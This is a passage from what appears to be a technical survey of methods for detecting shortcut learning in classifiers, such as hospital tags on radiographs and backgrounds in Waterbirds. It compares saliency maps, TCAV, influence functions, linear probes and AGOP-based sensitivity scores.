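| Dormant x₃x₄ | Yes, if x₃ or x₄ is non-zero | Only if both change together | Yes |
| Step between clusters | Only if some inputs lie in the gap | Yes | Yes |
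| Ripple in x₁ | No | Yes | No, in the cosine network above |

For the first check, it makes sense to compute separate AGOPs for the training data, for inputs from the setting where the model will be used, and for inputs to which the auditor has added a suspected feature. Recording each coordinate's largest squared derivative alongside the average takes almost no extra computation. A feature that matters on only a few inputs in the sample then shows up in the maximum even if its average is small.

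For larger changes, Lamboni and colleagues give a convenient formula. Replace feature j in each input with its value from another, randomly chosen input, and average half the squared change in the output:

Vⱼ = ½ E[(f(x) − f(x with feature j replaced))²]

For independent inputs, this is exactly the variance for which the derivatives give only a bound. It gives 0.005 for x₁ in the cosine function and 3.29 for x₂, which ranks them correctly. The changes are also realistic in size because the new values come from real inputs. But each feature needs its own forward passes, while one backward pass gives the derivatives for all features. For images, this is therefore practical only for regions that the auditor already suspects.

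Changing one feature at a time can still miss a dormant combination. At the input (1, 1, 0, 0), raising x₃ from 0 to 2 leaves the output of the first function at 0.02, because x₄ is still zero. Raising both to 2 increases the output to 4.02. The NFM is most useful when there are too many combinations to try, as with thousands of pixels. If the weights amplify a region that is dark on the AGOP diagonal, the auditor can look for inputs that have something in that region, or add something there. Such a region may also be a false alarm, since unused pixels can keep large initial weights.

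## Hospital tags on radiographs: three kinds of explanation tested on unknown shortcuts

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes how some pneumonia classifiers came to depend on hospital identifiers instead of medical signs. The experimenters who planted the gold and black stars knew where to look for them. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) considers an engineer who doesn't know what shortcut to look for. She has a trained network that detects arthritis in knee radiographs, and a hospital is about to use it. She doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag in the images.

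The researchers tested three kinds of explanation that might alert her. Saliency maps estimate how much each pixel matters for one prediction. Concept tests measure how a class score responds to a property the user names. The third kind ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. The study did not include the AGOP, but the AGOP's diagonal is closely related to the simplest saliency map.

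### Four saliency maps and the AGOP diagonal

All four saliency methods in the study start from the gradient of a class score f at an image x:

- The input gradient map shows |∂f/∂xⱼ|, the size of the partial derivative for each pixel j.
- SmoothGrad adds random noise ε to the image N times and averages the gradients, (1/N) Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ). The study used 50 noisy copies.
- Integrated gradients average the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image x′ to the real one, then multiply by the difference between the two images, pixel by pixel: (x − x′) × ∫₀¹ ∇f(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt. The baseline in the study was a black image.
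- Guided backpropagation alters the backward pass by also discarding negative gradients at each ReLU unit, so the result is no longer the gradient of the model.

The AGOP diagonal is the input gradient map squared at each pixel and averaged over many images. SmoothGrad averages signed gradients over noisy copies of one image, so it explains only a single prediction.

Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, which is black. Radiographs are often black in the corners, and those black pixels get a value of exactly zero on the map, however strongly the model would respond to a tag there. The AGOP diagonal doesn't include this multiplication, so it can be nonzero at black pixels.

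### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

The study used radiographs of hands in five stages of bone development, radiographs of knees with five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. To create a shortcut, the researchers added vertical stripes, a blurred background, or a tag with the letters MGH to the training images of a single class. For the hands, this class was pre-puberty. They trained five networks for each condition.

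Adebayo and colleagues then checked that each network relied on its signal. They took images that lacked the signal and that the network assigned to another class, added the signal, and measured the share that the network then assigned to the signal's class. They called this share the spurious score. For example, if adding the tag to 200 such hand radiographs moves 170 of them into the pre-puberty class, the score is 0.85. They called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and every class.

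The spurious score measures reliance directly, by adding the tag to images, but it counts only changed labels. The engineer can't use it to discover the tag, because she would have to know about the tag to add it. The cut-offs also exclude every network with a score between 0.1 and 0.85, so the study doesn't show how the explanations behave when a tag flips 40% of predictions, which would matter a great deal to a hospital.

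For saliency maps, the researchers made three main comparisons:

- The known-signal measure compares a spurious network's map of an image that contains the signal with an ideal map that marks only the signal.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the maps that a spurious and a normal network give for the same image without the signal. If the maps are alike, the engineer has nothing to notice.
- The false-alarm measure compares the maps of the two networks for an image with the signal. If these are alike, the map could make her suspect a network that ignores the signal.

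Each comparison uses the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures. The researchers treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high.

### What the saliency maps showed

For the hand radiographs, the average similarities were:

| Comparison | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backprop. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
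| Known signal, tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known signal, blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern, tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Cause for concern, blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm, tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

When the image contained the tag, the maps of a spurious network marked it fairly well. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) reports a similar result for audio. The experimenters added a cough to the training data of an emotion classifier. On recordings with the cough, the explanation located it with an average AUC of 0.92 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

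The blur was much harder to detect. Its known-signal values ranged from 0.13 to 0.35 across the three datasets, even though the inspected images had the blur. One appendix table gives values from 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hands, which is hard to reconcile with that range. The exact numbers for the blur are therefore less reliable than those for the tag.

False alarms are a serious problem even for the tag. Adebayo and colleagues also compared normal networks' maps of tagged images with the ideal map for a spurious network. For dog photographs and the input gradient, the similarity was 0.76, compared with 0.71 for the spurious network's own map, so the map resembled the tag slightly more when the network ignored the tag. For hands, the normal networks' maps scored lower, as expected, but the gap was small (0.56 against 0.65). An engineer who sees a bright tag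 on one of these maps can't conclude that the network relies on the tag.

The cause-for-concern results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that the maps don't reveal an unknown signal. The conclusion fits guided backpropagation, whose maps for the spurious and normal networks were moderately or highly similar on the researchers' own scale. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, cite earlier tests in which this method gave much the same maps after the model was randomised. But for the other three methods, the values for the tag were between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity on that scale, so the two networks' maps differed a good deal on images without any tag.

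This difference is hard to interpret because two normal networks with different starting weights might also give quite different maps. The study trained five networks per condition but doesn't report how much the maps of normal networks differ from each other. The engineer also has only one network, so she can't compare it with a normal one. And a map that differs from the normal one need not highlight the corner where the tag would be.

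The similarity index is another source of uncertainty. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) applied it to artificial maps of pure noise, which still scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure. Adebayo and colleagues had found values near zero for pairs of random images, so the two groups presumably scaled their maps differently. Cut-offs such as 0.75 may therefore mean little outside the study in which they were set.

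### Concepts that the user has to name

The second kind of explanation was TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Been Kim, one of the study's researchers, had introduced with others in 2018. The user collects images that share a concept, such as a hospital tag, and trains a linear classifier to separate the network's internal activations h for these images from those for other images. The classifier's weight vector c is the concept's direction. For each image of a class, the method computes ∇ₕf · c, the derivative of the class score f along c. The TCAV score is the share of images for which this derivative is positive.

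For the AGOP A taken at the same layer, cᵀAc is the mean square of the same derivatives. If the derivative is 0.001 on every image, the TCAV score is 1, its maximum, while cᵀAc is one millionth. The AGOP would therefore distinguish a faint response from a strong one, but it would lose the derivative's sign.

For the hand radiographs, Adebayo and colleagues used six anatomical concepts that a radiologist would inspect, including the wrist and the finger joints. When they added the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV detected the spurious networks' reliance on it, but it failed to detect the blur even when they tested for it. With only the anatomical concepts, they found no significant difference between the scores of spurious and normal networks. That result gives an engineer nothing to act on, although it doesn't prove that the scores are the same. TCAV did produce fewer false alarms than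 the saliency maps.

Finding the concepts automatically might remove the need to name them. The researchers tried the first step of one such method, which cuts images into segments and treats clusters of similar segments as concepts. The segmentation separated the tag from the rest of the image in only 25% of examples, and it didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) instead looks inside vision transformers for features that strongly affect a class but rarely occur with that class in unbiased images. The user does not have to name a concept, but someone still has to supply images without the correlation. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes the limits of a related approach, sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, each active on few inputs. They show promise when the spurious feature is simple,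 but often find nothing on data unlike the training set.

Concept scores can also move in the wrong direction. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes networks trained with a planted shortcut at rates from 0% to 100%. As a network comes to rely on the shortcut, its accuracy on clean images falls, and a good explanation should give less weight to the real concepts. Accuracy and weight should therefore be positively correlated, but for a method based on concept vectors, the correlation on CelebA was −0.84. The weights on real concepts rose sharply at the 100% rate, when the network had stopped using those concepts. On a second dataset, the correlation was −0.28 and not significant.

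### Influential training images

The third kind of explanation uses influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test image would change if one training image had more or less weight. When Adebayo and colleagues gave a spurious network a tagged test image, tagged images made up a larger share of the training images ranked most influential. An engineer who tests a tagged image and notices the tags in the results could therefore find the shortcut. When the test image had no tag, they found no significant difference between the networks.

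A common quality check made the spurious networks look better than they were. It measures how many of the top-ranked training images belong to the same class as the test image, and a sound model should normally score highly. But the tag appeared in only one class, so a network that matched images by tag also matched them by class.

A more recent case suggests that an explanation can sometimes reveal a signal that the test image doesn't contain. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a patch that the experimenters had added to the training images. They then inspected a misclassified test image without the patch. A saliency map couldn't show the missing patch, but the most influential training images were sheep with the patch. This is a single planted example, but it suggests starting with the model's mistakes instead of a random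 sample.

### Two hundred participants

Numerical similarity may not predict what a person will notice, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a user study. They asked 200 participants to judge a dog-breed classifier and say how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and left the other group blind. The median ratings were:

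| Explanation shown | Normal model, blind | Normal model, told | Spurious model, blind | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the participants who knew about possible signals and saw TCAV results rejected the spurious model, with a median of 2. Because participants who didn't know about them never rejected it, whichever explanation they saw, the study concludes that the methods are ineffective when the signal is unknown.

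The explanations did have some effect on blind participants, however. Without an explanation, they gave both models a median rating of 4. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, the median fell to 3 for the spurious model and stayed at 4 for the normal one, so participants doubted the spurious model more, but not enough to reject it. The training images lowered both models' ratings equally, so they didn't help participants tell the models apart.

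Nearly half of the participants reported limited or no familiarity with machine learning. An experienced auditor might do better, particularly with radiographs, where some knowledge of anatomy would help. But radiologists are used to seeing hospital tags and may be less suspicious of them.

### Information that people can't see

Cardozo and colleagues asked whether the explanations contain information about unknown signals that people fail to notice. They replaced the human judge with a classifier that takes one explanation and predicts whether it came from a spurious or a normal model. For each planted signal, they trained 100 models of each kind from different starting weights. They then trained the classifier on the explanations of 70 pairs. Its accuracy on the remaining 30 is the Explainer Divergence Score, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

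The three explanation methods were integrated gradients, training-image ranking, and concept extraction. The models classified simple shapes in dSprites and 3dshapes, two datasets of computer-generated images. The planted signals included a small square in the corner and random noise over the whole image.

| Dataset and signal | Integrated gradients | Training images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
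| dSprites, square | 0.799 | 0.887 | 0.715 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.717 | 0.795 | 0.744 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.000 | 0.675 | 0.595 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.987 | 0.703 | 0.569 |

All the scores are above 0.5, even for images that lacked the signal and belonged to a class that had never carried it. On 3dshapes, the classifier used integrated gradients maps of such images to identify the spurious models with 98% to 100% accuracy, although a person would see nothing unusual in the maps. Noise spread over the whole image reduced the 3dshapes scores only slightly, which is more encouraging than the blur results on radiographs.

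This answers the claim that the explanations are empty, but it doesn't help the engineer much. To train the classifier, someone has to build 70 models that rely on the signal, which means choosing the signal first. The signal is unknown only in the sense that the inspected image may lack it. A more relevant test would train the classifier on models that rely on squares and then test it on models that rely on stripes. The classifier might also be detecting side effects of training on altered data, such as a change in the overall size of the gradients, which don't show where the shortcut is.

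### How well gradients explain single images

The doubts about saliency maps extend to the input gradient itself. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli tested the assumption that pixels with larger gradients matter more to a prediction. They ranked the pixels of each image by gradient size, then made one dataset with only the top-ranked pixels and another with only the bottom-ranked ones. If the assumption holds, a new network trained on the first dataset should be more accurate than one trained on the second.

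This was true for a small fully connected network on photographs of house numbers. On pictures of clothing, the gradient ranking was no better than a random one. For residual networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest whenever the datasets kept less than 40% of the pixels.

However, retraining measures how much information the pixels contain about the label, and the original network may not have used all of it. In the images that joined a digit to a photograph, the photograph predicted the label perfectly, but the networks ignored it. A gradient map of such a network would correctly rank the photograph low. A new network trained on the photograph alone could still do well, in which case the retraining test would wrongly count against the map.

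The same researchers' second experiment avoids this problem. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other has a fixed pattern with no information. The networks were 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions, so they relied on the digit. But the gradient maps highlighted both blocks. When the researchers always put the digit at the top, the maps highlighted only the digit.

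In what Shah, Jain and Netrapalli call feature leakage, a map for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images. They prove a version of this for very wide networks with one hidden layer, on data where the informative block can be any of the first d/2 blocks and the rest contain only noise. Some classifier that separates the classes with the largest possible margin has a loss gradient that, for every image, is the same size in all of the first d/2 blocks and zero in the others.

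Networks trained to resist small adversarial changes to their inputs had much less leakage and did better on the pixel test. An auditor can't easily use this, because retraining the network this way would produce a different network from the one being audited.

### Averaging maps over a dataset

Two more recent studies combine saliency maps from many images, which brings them closer to the AGOP. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, divide each image into blocks, rank the blocks by average saliency, and take each block's median rank over the test set. They do this for the network under audit, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict a sensitive attribute such as gender. They take it as evidence of a shortcut if the audited network's ranking resembles the attribute network's more than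 the balanced network's ranking can explain.

In one experiment, a network learned to detect blond hair from 10,000 CelebA faces that included only 25 blond men and 25 women with other hair colours. The correlation with the gender network, after controlling for the balanced network, was 0.96. It fell below zero as the researchers raised the share of blond men and non-blond women to 40%. On chest radiographs with a similar link between disease and sex, the correlation started at 0.91 and fell towards zero. The correlations were stable when the researchers retrained the networks, whereas pixel-level maps are often noisy.

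To check the maps, the researchers reduced the weight of the suspected regions inside the network and increased the weight of the regions that matter for the task. On the hair task, worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst) rose from 21% to 75%. Shifting the same weights to random places left it at 21% on average. On chest radiographs, where the suspected regions were spread over the image, the same network improved only from 26% to 30%. The method was therefore most useful for a shortcut with a definite location in aligned images, such as the planted star.

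It also requires someone to name the attribute, and a single map for the whole dataset can hide a shortcut that affects only some images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second problem by sorting the images into groups with similar maps. On five datasets, they found several patterns that a single average would have merged. Some groups also had far more errors than others, which helps an auditor decide where to look first.

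Masking gave weaker support for the shortcut maps. Covering the regions that the method linked to the task usually reduced accuracy more than covering random regions, but covering the shortcut regions had small and inconsistent effects. Grouping can also fail. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) found that an older method that clusters saliency maps performed poorly when the features were complex or when very few images broke the correlation.

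### What the AGOP would inherit

None of these studies tested the AGOP, so how far their findings apply to it is a matter of reasoning from its definition.

Averaging squared gradients over many images should reduce random variation, but it leaves a constant background created by the noise. Suppose each pixel's gradient contains random noise with standard deviation 2, and the pixels of a tag also have a constant gradient of 1. The expected squared gradient is 5 at the tag and 4 elsewhere. In a single map, the squares have a standard deviation of about 6, so the tag is invisible. Averaging over 2,500 images reduces this to about 0.1, and a statistical test can then detect the tag clearly. However, the tag is only 25% brighter than its surroundings, because the squared noise adds 4 to every pixel on average. The mean gradient would tend to 1 at the tag and 0 elsewhere, which gives much better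 contrast as long as the tag's effect has the same sign on every image.

As with the dormant feature in the constructed functions, averaging can't reveal a tag that is missing from the images if the network responds only where it is present. Take the earlier model f = x_core + 4x_tag and replace it with

f = x_core + 8[x_tag − ½]₊

where the brackets again turn negative values into 0. Both models raise the logit by exactly 4 when someone adds the tag, so they have the same spurious score. In the first model, the tag's diagonal entry is 16 whatever the images contain. In the second, it is 64 times the share of images that have the tag. That makes 32 if half of the images have it and 0.64 if 1% do, which is less than the core feature's entry of 1. If none do, it is zero, and the engineer would see a clean map however many images she averaged.

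Real networks probably lie between these two models. Feature leakage would help here, since it means a network can be sensitive to one location even when the informative feature is in another. The weak similarity between spurious and normal networks' gradient maps on tag-free radiographs also fits this, but it is indirect evidence. An easy direct test would be to compute the AGOP diagonal of Adebayo and colleagues' spurious networks on tag-free images and check whether the corner is bright.

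Leakage is also less of a fault in an average than in a single map. In the two-block experiment, the digit appears in both places across the dataset, so a diagonal that is bright in both is correct. But it isn't very informative, because a network that relied on the other block's pattern would produce the same diagonal.

The blur is harder to detect with the AGOP than the tag is, because blurring changes each pixel only slightly and changes every image differently. As with grass, no single direction in the AGOP represents it. If δᵢ is the change that blurring makes to image xᵢ, the first-order effect on the output is ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀδᵢ. An auditor who suspected blurring could average the squares of this quantity over the images, but it would be simpler to blur the images and see how the predictions change.

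False alarms would carry over as well. If a normal network's gradients are large at a tag's sharp edges, the average of their squares over tagged images will be large too. One control is to add a different mark to the same images, similar in size and contrast but never paired with any class in training. If the diagonal is just as bright at the new mark, the brightness at the tag is not evidence of a shortcut. By that point the engineer already suspects the tag, and she can compute the spurious score for it.

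## Birds and backgrounds: what a probe can and cannot show

An AGOP computed over pixels is poorly suited to detecting a blur or a grassy background, because neither is a fixed pattern of pixels. Deeper in a network, a background may shift the activations in roughly the same direction wherever it appears in the image. Researchers can look for that direction with a linear probe, a small model trained to predict one property from the network's activations. They often study this using bird photographs with misleading backgrounds.

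### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and puffins, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or lake, and 95% of the landbirds in front of a forest:

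| Training images | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

In the validation and test images, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

Average accuracy can hide a failure on a small group. If the groups had the same proportions as in the training set, a network that misclassified 40% of the waterbirds on land and nothing else would still average 99.5% accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also report worst-group accuracy. Their 50-layer residual network reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. When they stopped training after one pass through the data, the average fell only to 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7%.

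To find out how much the backgrounds contribute to these errors, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested networks on the same birds against plain grey. They trained four networks, all starting from weights learned on ImageNet, and measured worst-group accuracy:

| Training images | Tested on original backgrounds | Tested on grey |
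|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The second and third networks recognise the birds almost as well as the others once the background is gone, so misleading backgrounds cause most of their errors.

The last row shows that worst-group accuracy depends on more than reliance on a learned shortcut. The network trained on grey backgrounds was not exposed to the 95% correlation, yet it did about as badly on the original test images as the network that was. Real scenery may lower the accuracy of a network trained on plain grey, or the ImageNet training may already have linked water with certain birds.

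### How a linear probe works

To train a linear probe, a researcher runs images labelled for some property through a trained network and records the activations at one layer as a vector h for each image. The probe computes v·h + b and predicts that the property is present if the result is positive. Logistic regression fits the direction v and the constant b to maximize the probability of the correct labels, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The probe's accuracy on new images measures how well a linear rule can predict the property from that layer's activations.

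A flexible probe may reach high accuracy by learning the task itself instead of reading what the network has learned. To check for this, researchers compare the probe's accuracy on the real task with its accuracy on a control task with arbitrary labels, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the information is missing. For example, if two activations are each +1 or −1 and the property is whether they differ, no linear probe can recover it, although the two activations determine it completely.

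The probe can also learn a shortcut of its own. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) gives the example of a probe for the position of a robot's target object. If the target in its training data was always a red mug, the probe may just locate the red mug. A probe for bird type trained on the skewed Waterbirds images could reach 95% accuracy from the background alone, but its accuracy would drop to 50% on balanced images.

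### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of a classifier is a linear rule applied to activations. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the rest of the network fixed and retrained this layer from scratch by logistic regression. They used held-out images with equal numbers from all four groups. In effect, they trained a linear probe for bird type and used it as the network's output. They had only about 500 balanced images for 2,048 activations, so they added a penalty that sets many weights to zero.

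On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, where the task was to detect blond hair and gender was the spurious feature, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. The method also worked on a network whose earlier layers were trained without any images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, raising worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9%. The networks had encoded the birds well, but their last layers gave too much weight to the background.

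Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, conclude that retraining the last layer helps mainly because the held-out images are balanced. Retraining didn't help when those images had the same imbalance as the training data.

Much of the bird information in networks trained on Waterbirds also seems to come from ImageNet. A network trained on Waterbirds from random starting weights reached only 53.9% accuracy on its worst group after retraining, whereas one trained on ImageNet and never on Waterbirds reached 88.7%. Waterbirds has 4,795 images, which is probably too few for a network to learn to recognise birds from scratch. On CelebA, which is much larger, networks trained from random weights still reached 85.0%.

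A perfect shortcut can also prevent a network from learning the harder feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with a task from Shah and colleagues in which each image combines a digit with a car or truck. A new last layer could hardly tell cars from trucks when the digit had always matched the label in training, but it could do so with high accuracy when the digit had matched in 99% of the images.

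### Readable but not used

Retraining the last layer shows why a probe's accuracy can't measure reliance. Retraining doesn't change the activations below that layer, so a probe for the background has the same accuracy before and after. But the network's worst-group accuracy differs by 18 percentage points, because the two last layers use the activations differently.

A network can even encode a feature that was never useful for its training task. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network only to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They then trained a new last layer on images that joined a digit to a coat or a dress, and it distinguished coats from dresses with 92.1% accuracy. The earlier layers had learned nothing about clothing, but their responses to strokes and edges evidently differed enough between coats and dresses for the new layer to separate the two.

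Measuring reliance requires changing the input. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) did this for networks trained on images that pair a digit with a photograph, which determines the class. They replaced each half with the same half of another image and measured how much the output changed. In the original network, the photograph accounted for 69.9% of the total effect. Retraining the last layer raised this to 81.6%, compared with 95.6% for a network trained on data where the digit was not correlated with the class. The retrained network still relied on the digit to some extent.

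Chew and Wang trace this to the averaging step before the last layer. Many of the network's filters respond to both the digit and the photograph, but at different places in the image. Averaging over all positions merges the two responses into one number, which makes it hard for a new last layer to keep one and drop the other.

### Sensitivity along a probe direction

An auditor can combine a probe with the AGOP to test whether the output responds to what the probe reads. The auditor computes the AGOP A with respect to the layer's activations h instead of the pixels, and scales the probe's direction v to length 1. Then vᵀAv is the logit's mean squared derivative along v, as with the concept directions for the hand radiographs.

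At the last layer, the calculation is exact. The logit is w·h plus a constant, so its gradient is w for every image, A is wwᵀ, and

vᵀAv = (w·v)²

Suppose there are three activations and the last layer's weights are w = (3, 1, 0). Probes find the background along (1, 0, 0), the type of bird along (0, 1, 0), and whether the photograph was taken at dusk along (0, 0, 1). All three probes may be perfectly accurate, but the background scores 9 and the bird scores 1. Dusk scores 0 because the last layer gives the third activation zero weight.

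If retraining changes the weights to (0.5, 3, 0), the background's score falls to 0.25 and the bird's rises to 9, but the probes and their accuracy stay the same.

The AGOP would be much less informative here without the probes. Since A = wwᵀ, its only eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue points along w, which mixes background and bird. The probes supply directions with known meanings, and the AGOP measures how sensitive the output is to each one.

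At earlier layers, the gradient varies between images because the layers that follow are nonlinear. The score therefore averages gradients that differ between images and, as with pixels, depends on which images are in the sample.

### Choosing the direction

The score is unreliable if the direction is poor, and the most accurate probe may have a poor direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trained probes to read people's birth years from the activations of the language model Llama-2-7B. To test a direction, they took the activations for one person and replaced the component along that direction with another person's. If the model uses the direction, the decade it predicts should move towards the second person's.

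An ordinary least-squares probe fitted the birth years best, with a mean squared error of 0.07 on a scale where the birth years have variance 1. But swapping along its direction left the error in the predicted decade at 13.7, the same as with no swap. A probe with a penalty on large weights fitted the birth years less well, with an error of 0.25, yet swapping along its direction reduced the decade error to 7.1. This is close to the 6.4 that the researchers got by choosing a direction for its effect on the output.

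They explain the difference with a formula. If the activations are expressed in uncorrelated coordinates, the probe's weight on each coordinate is

weight = c / (s² + λ/n)

where c is the coordinate's covariance with the property, s² is its variance, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, a coordinate that hardly varies can get a huge weight from a tiny accidental covariance.

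For example, suppose the network uses only the first of two coordinates. That coordinate has standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.8 with the property, which also has standard deviation 1. The second coordinate has standard deviation 0.001 and an accidental correlation of 0.01 with the property, which is typical with 8,000 examples. Without a penalty, the probe's weights are 0.8 and 0.01/0.001 = 10, so it points almost entirely along the coordinate that the network ignores. The probe's readings are still good, because the second coordinate varies so little that it adds only about 0.01 to them.

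If the logit equals the first coordinate, this probe's score, vᵀAv, is 0.64/100.64, or about 0.006. An auditor would conclude that the network ignores the property, although the logit depends on nothing else. With λ/n = 0.01, the weights become 0.79 and 0.001, and the score rises to almost exactly 1. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores the property unless the auditor has penalised large weights. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by the effect of interventions rather than by the probe's accuracy.

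Correlated features can cause the opposite error. Suppose the last layer uses only the bird, with w = (0, 1, 0). In the skewed training images, the type of bird also predicts the background, so a background probe trained on them might point along (1, 1, 0)/√2. Its score would be 0.5, which would wrongly suggest that the network relies on the background. Training the probe on balanced images would remove this source of error, but it requires labels for both the bird and the background.

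The scale of the activations also matters, for the same reason that the units of the inputs do. With w = (3, 1, 0), the background scores nine times as high as the bird. But if the standard deviation is 0.1 for the background activation and 3 for the bird activation, their contributions to the logit have standard deviations of 0.3 and 3. Multiplying each score by the variance of the activations along its direction gives 0.09 for the background and 9 for the bird, which reverses the ranking.

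With Waterbirds, an auditor can paste the same bird onto another background and record the change in the logit, which avoids having to choose a direction. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the logit of a full image is close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone, so a background shifts the logit by about the same amount whichever bird is in front of it. Combining a probe with the AGOP makes more sense when the property is easy to label but hard to edit, such as a patient's age in a radiograph.

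### Looking for shortcuts without naming them

A probe needs labelled examples of the property, so it would not help an engineer who has never thought of hospital tags. In *ShortcutProbe*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) try to find shortcuts in the activations without labels for the spurious feature. Their method uses the network's mistakes instead of training a probe for a chosen property. If a network labels both a waterbird and a landbird as waterbirds, the two images may share something that misleads it, such as water.

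The method has three steps:

1. Take held-out images and, for each class, collect those that the network correctly assigns to it and those that it wrongly assigns to it. In practice, the researchers approximate these two sets by images with low and high loss, and keep the ones with the most confident predictions.
2. Learn a small set of directions in the space of last-layer activations. When the method projects an image's activations onto these directions and discards the rest, the last layer should still predict the same class. A second term in the loss keeps the projection close to the original activations.
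3. Retrain the last layer to classify the full activations correctly while making it do badly on the projected ones. The method does this by minimising the first loss divided by the second.

The researchers compared worst-group accuracy with that of ordinary last-layer retraining, using the same half of the validation data for both. Neither method had labels for the spurious feature:

| Dataset | Original network | Last-layer retraining | ShortcutProbe |
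|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 80.3% | 90.3% | 90.8% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 45.6% | 72.2% | 83.4% |
| CheXpert (chest radiographs) | 22.0% | 72.7% | 75.0% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 67.0% | 72.6% | 74.3% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 58.5% | 76.6% | 79.9% |

The gain over ordinary retraining is large only on CelebA. On Waterbirds it is 0.5 points, well within the variation between runs. The Waterbirds validation images are already balanced between backgrounds, and this balance alone explains much of the improvement over the original network, as Hill and colleagues would predict. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA using group labels, so the labels still seem useful.

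These accuracies are weak evidence that the method finds the actual shortcuts. On CheXpert, retraining still helped when Zheng and colleagues replaced the learned directions with random ones. The best number of directions on that dataset was six, the same as its number of race and gender combinations, but this could be a coincidence.

The learned directions may also include features that the task needs. A landbird that the network mistakes for a waterbird may look like one, with white plumage like a gull's or a bill like a duck's. The two images then share a property of the birds, and the method would treat that property as a shortcut.

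To learn what the network relies on, an auditor would still have to interpret the directions. One way is to look at the images with the largest projections onto each direction and guess what they have in common. On Waterbirds, the auditor can easily check the guess by pasting those birds onto the other background and seeing whether the projections change.

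## Word overlap in language inference: tracing a shortcut to training examples

MultiNLI, one of the datasets Zheng and colleagues used to test ShortcutProbe, contains about 393,000 pairs of sentences. The task, called natural language inference, is to decide whether the second sentence in each pair (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise). For example, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor" but not from "The actor was paid by the judge".

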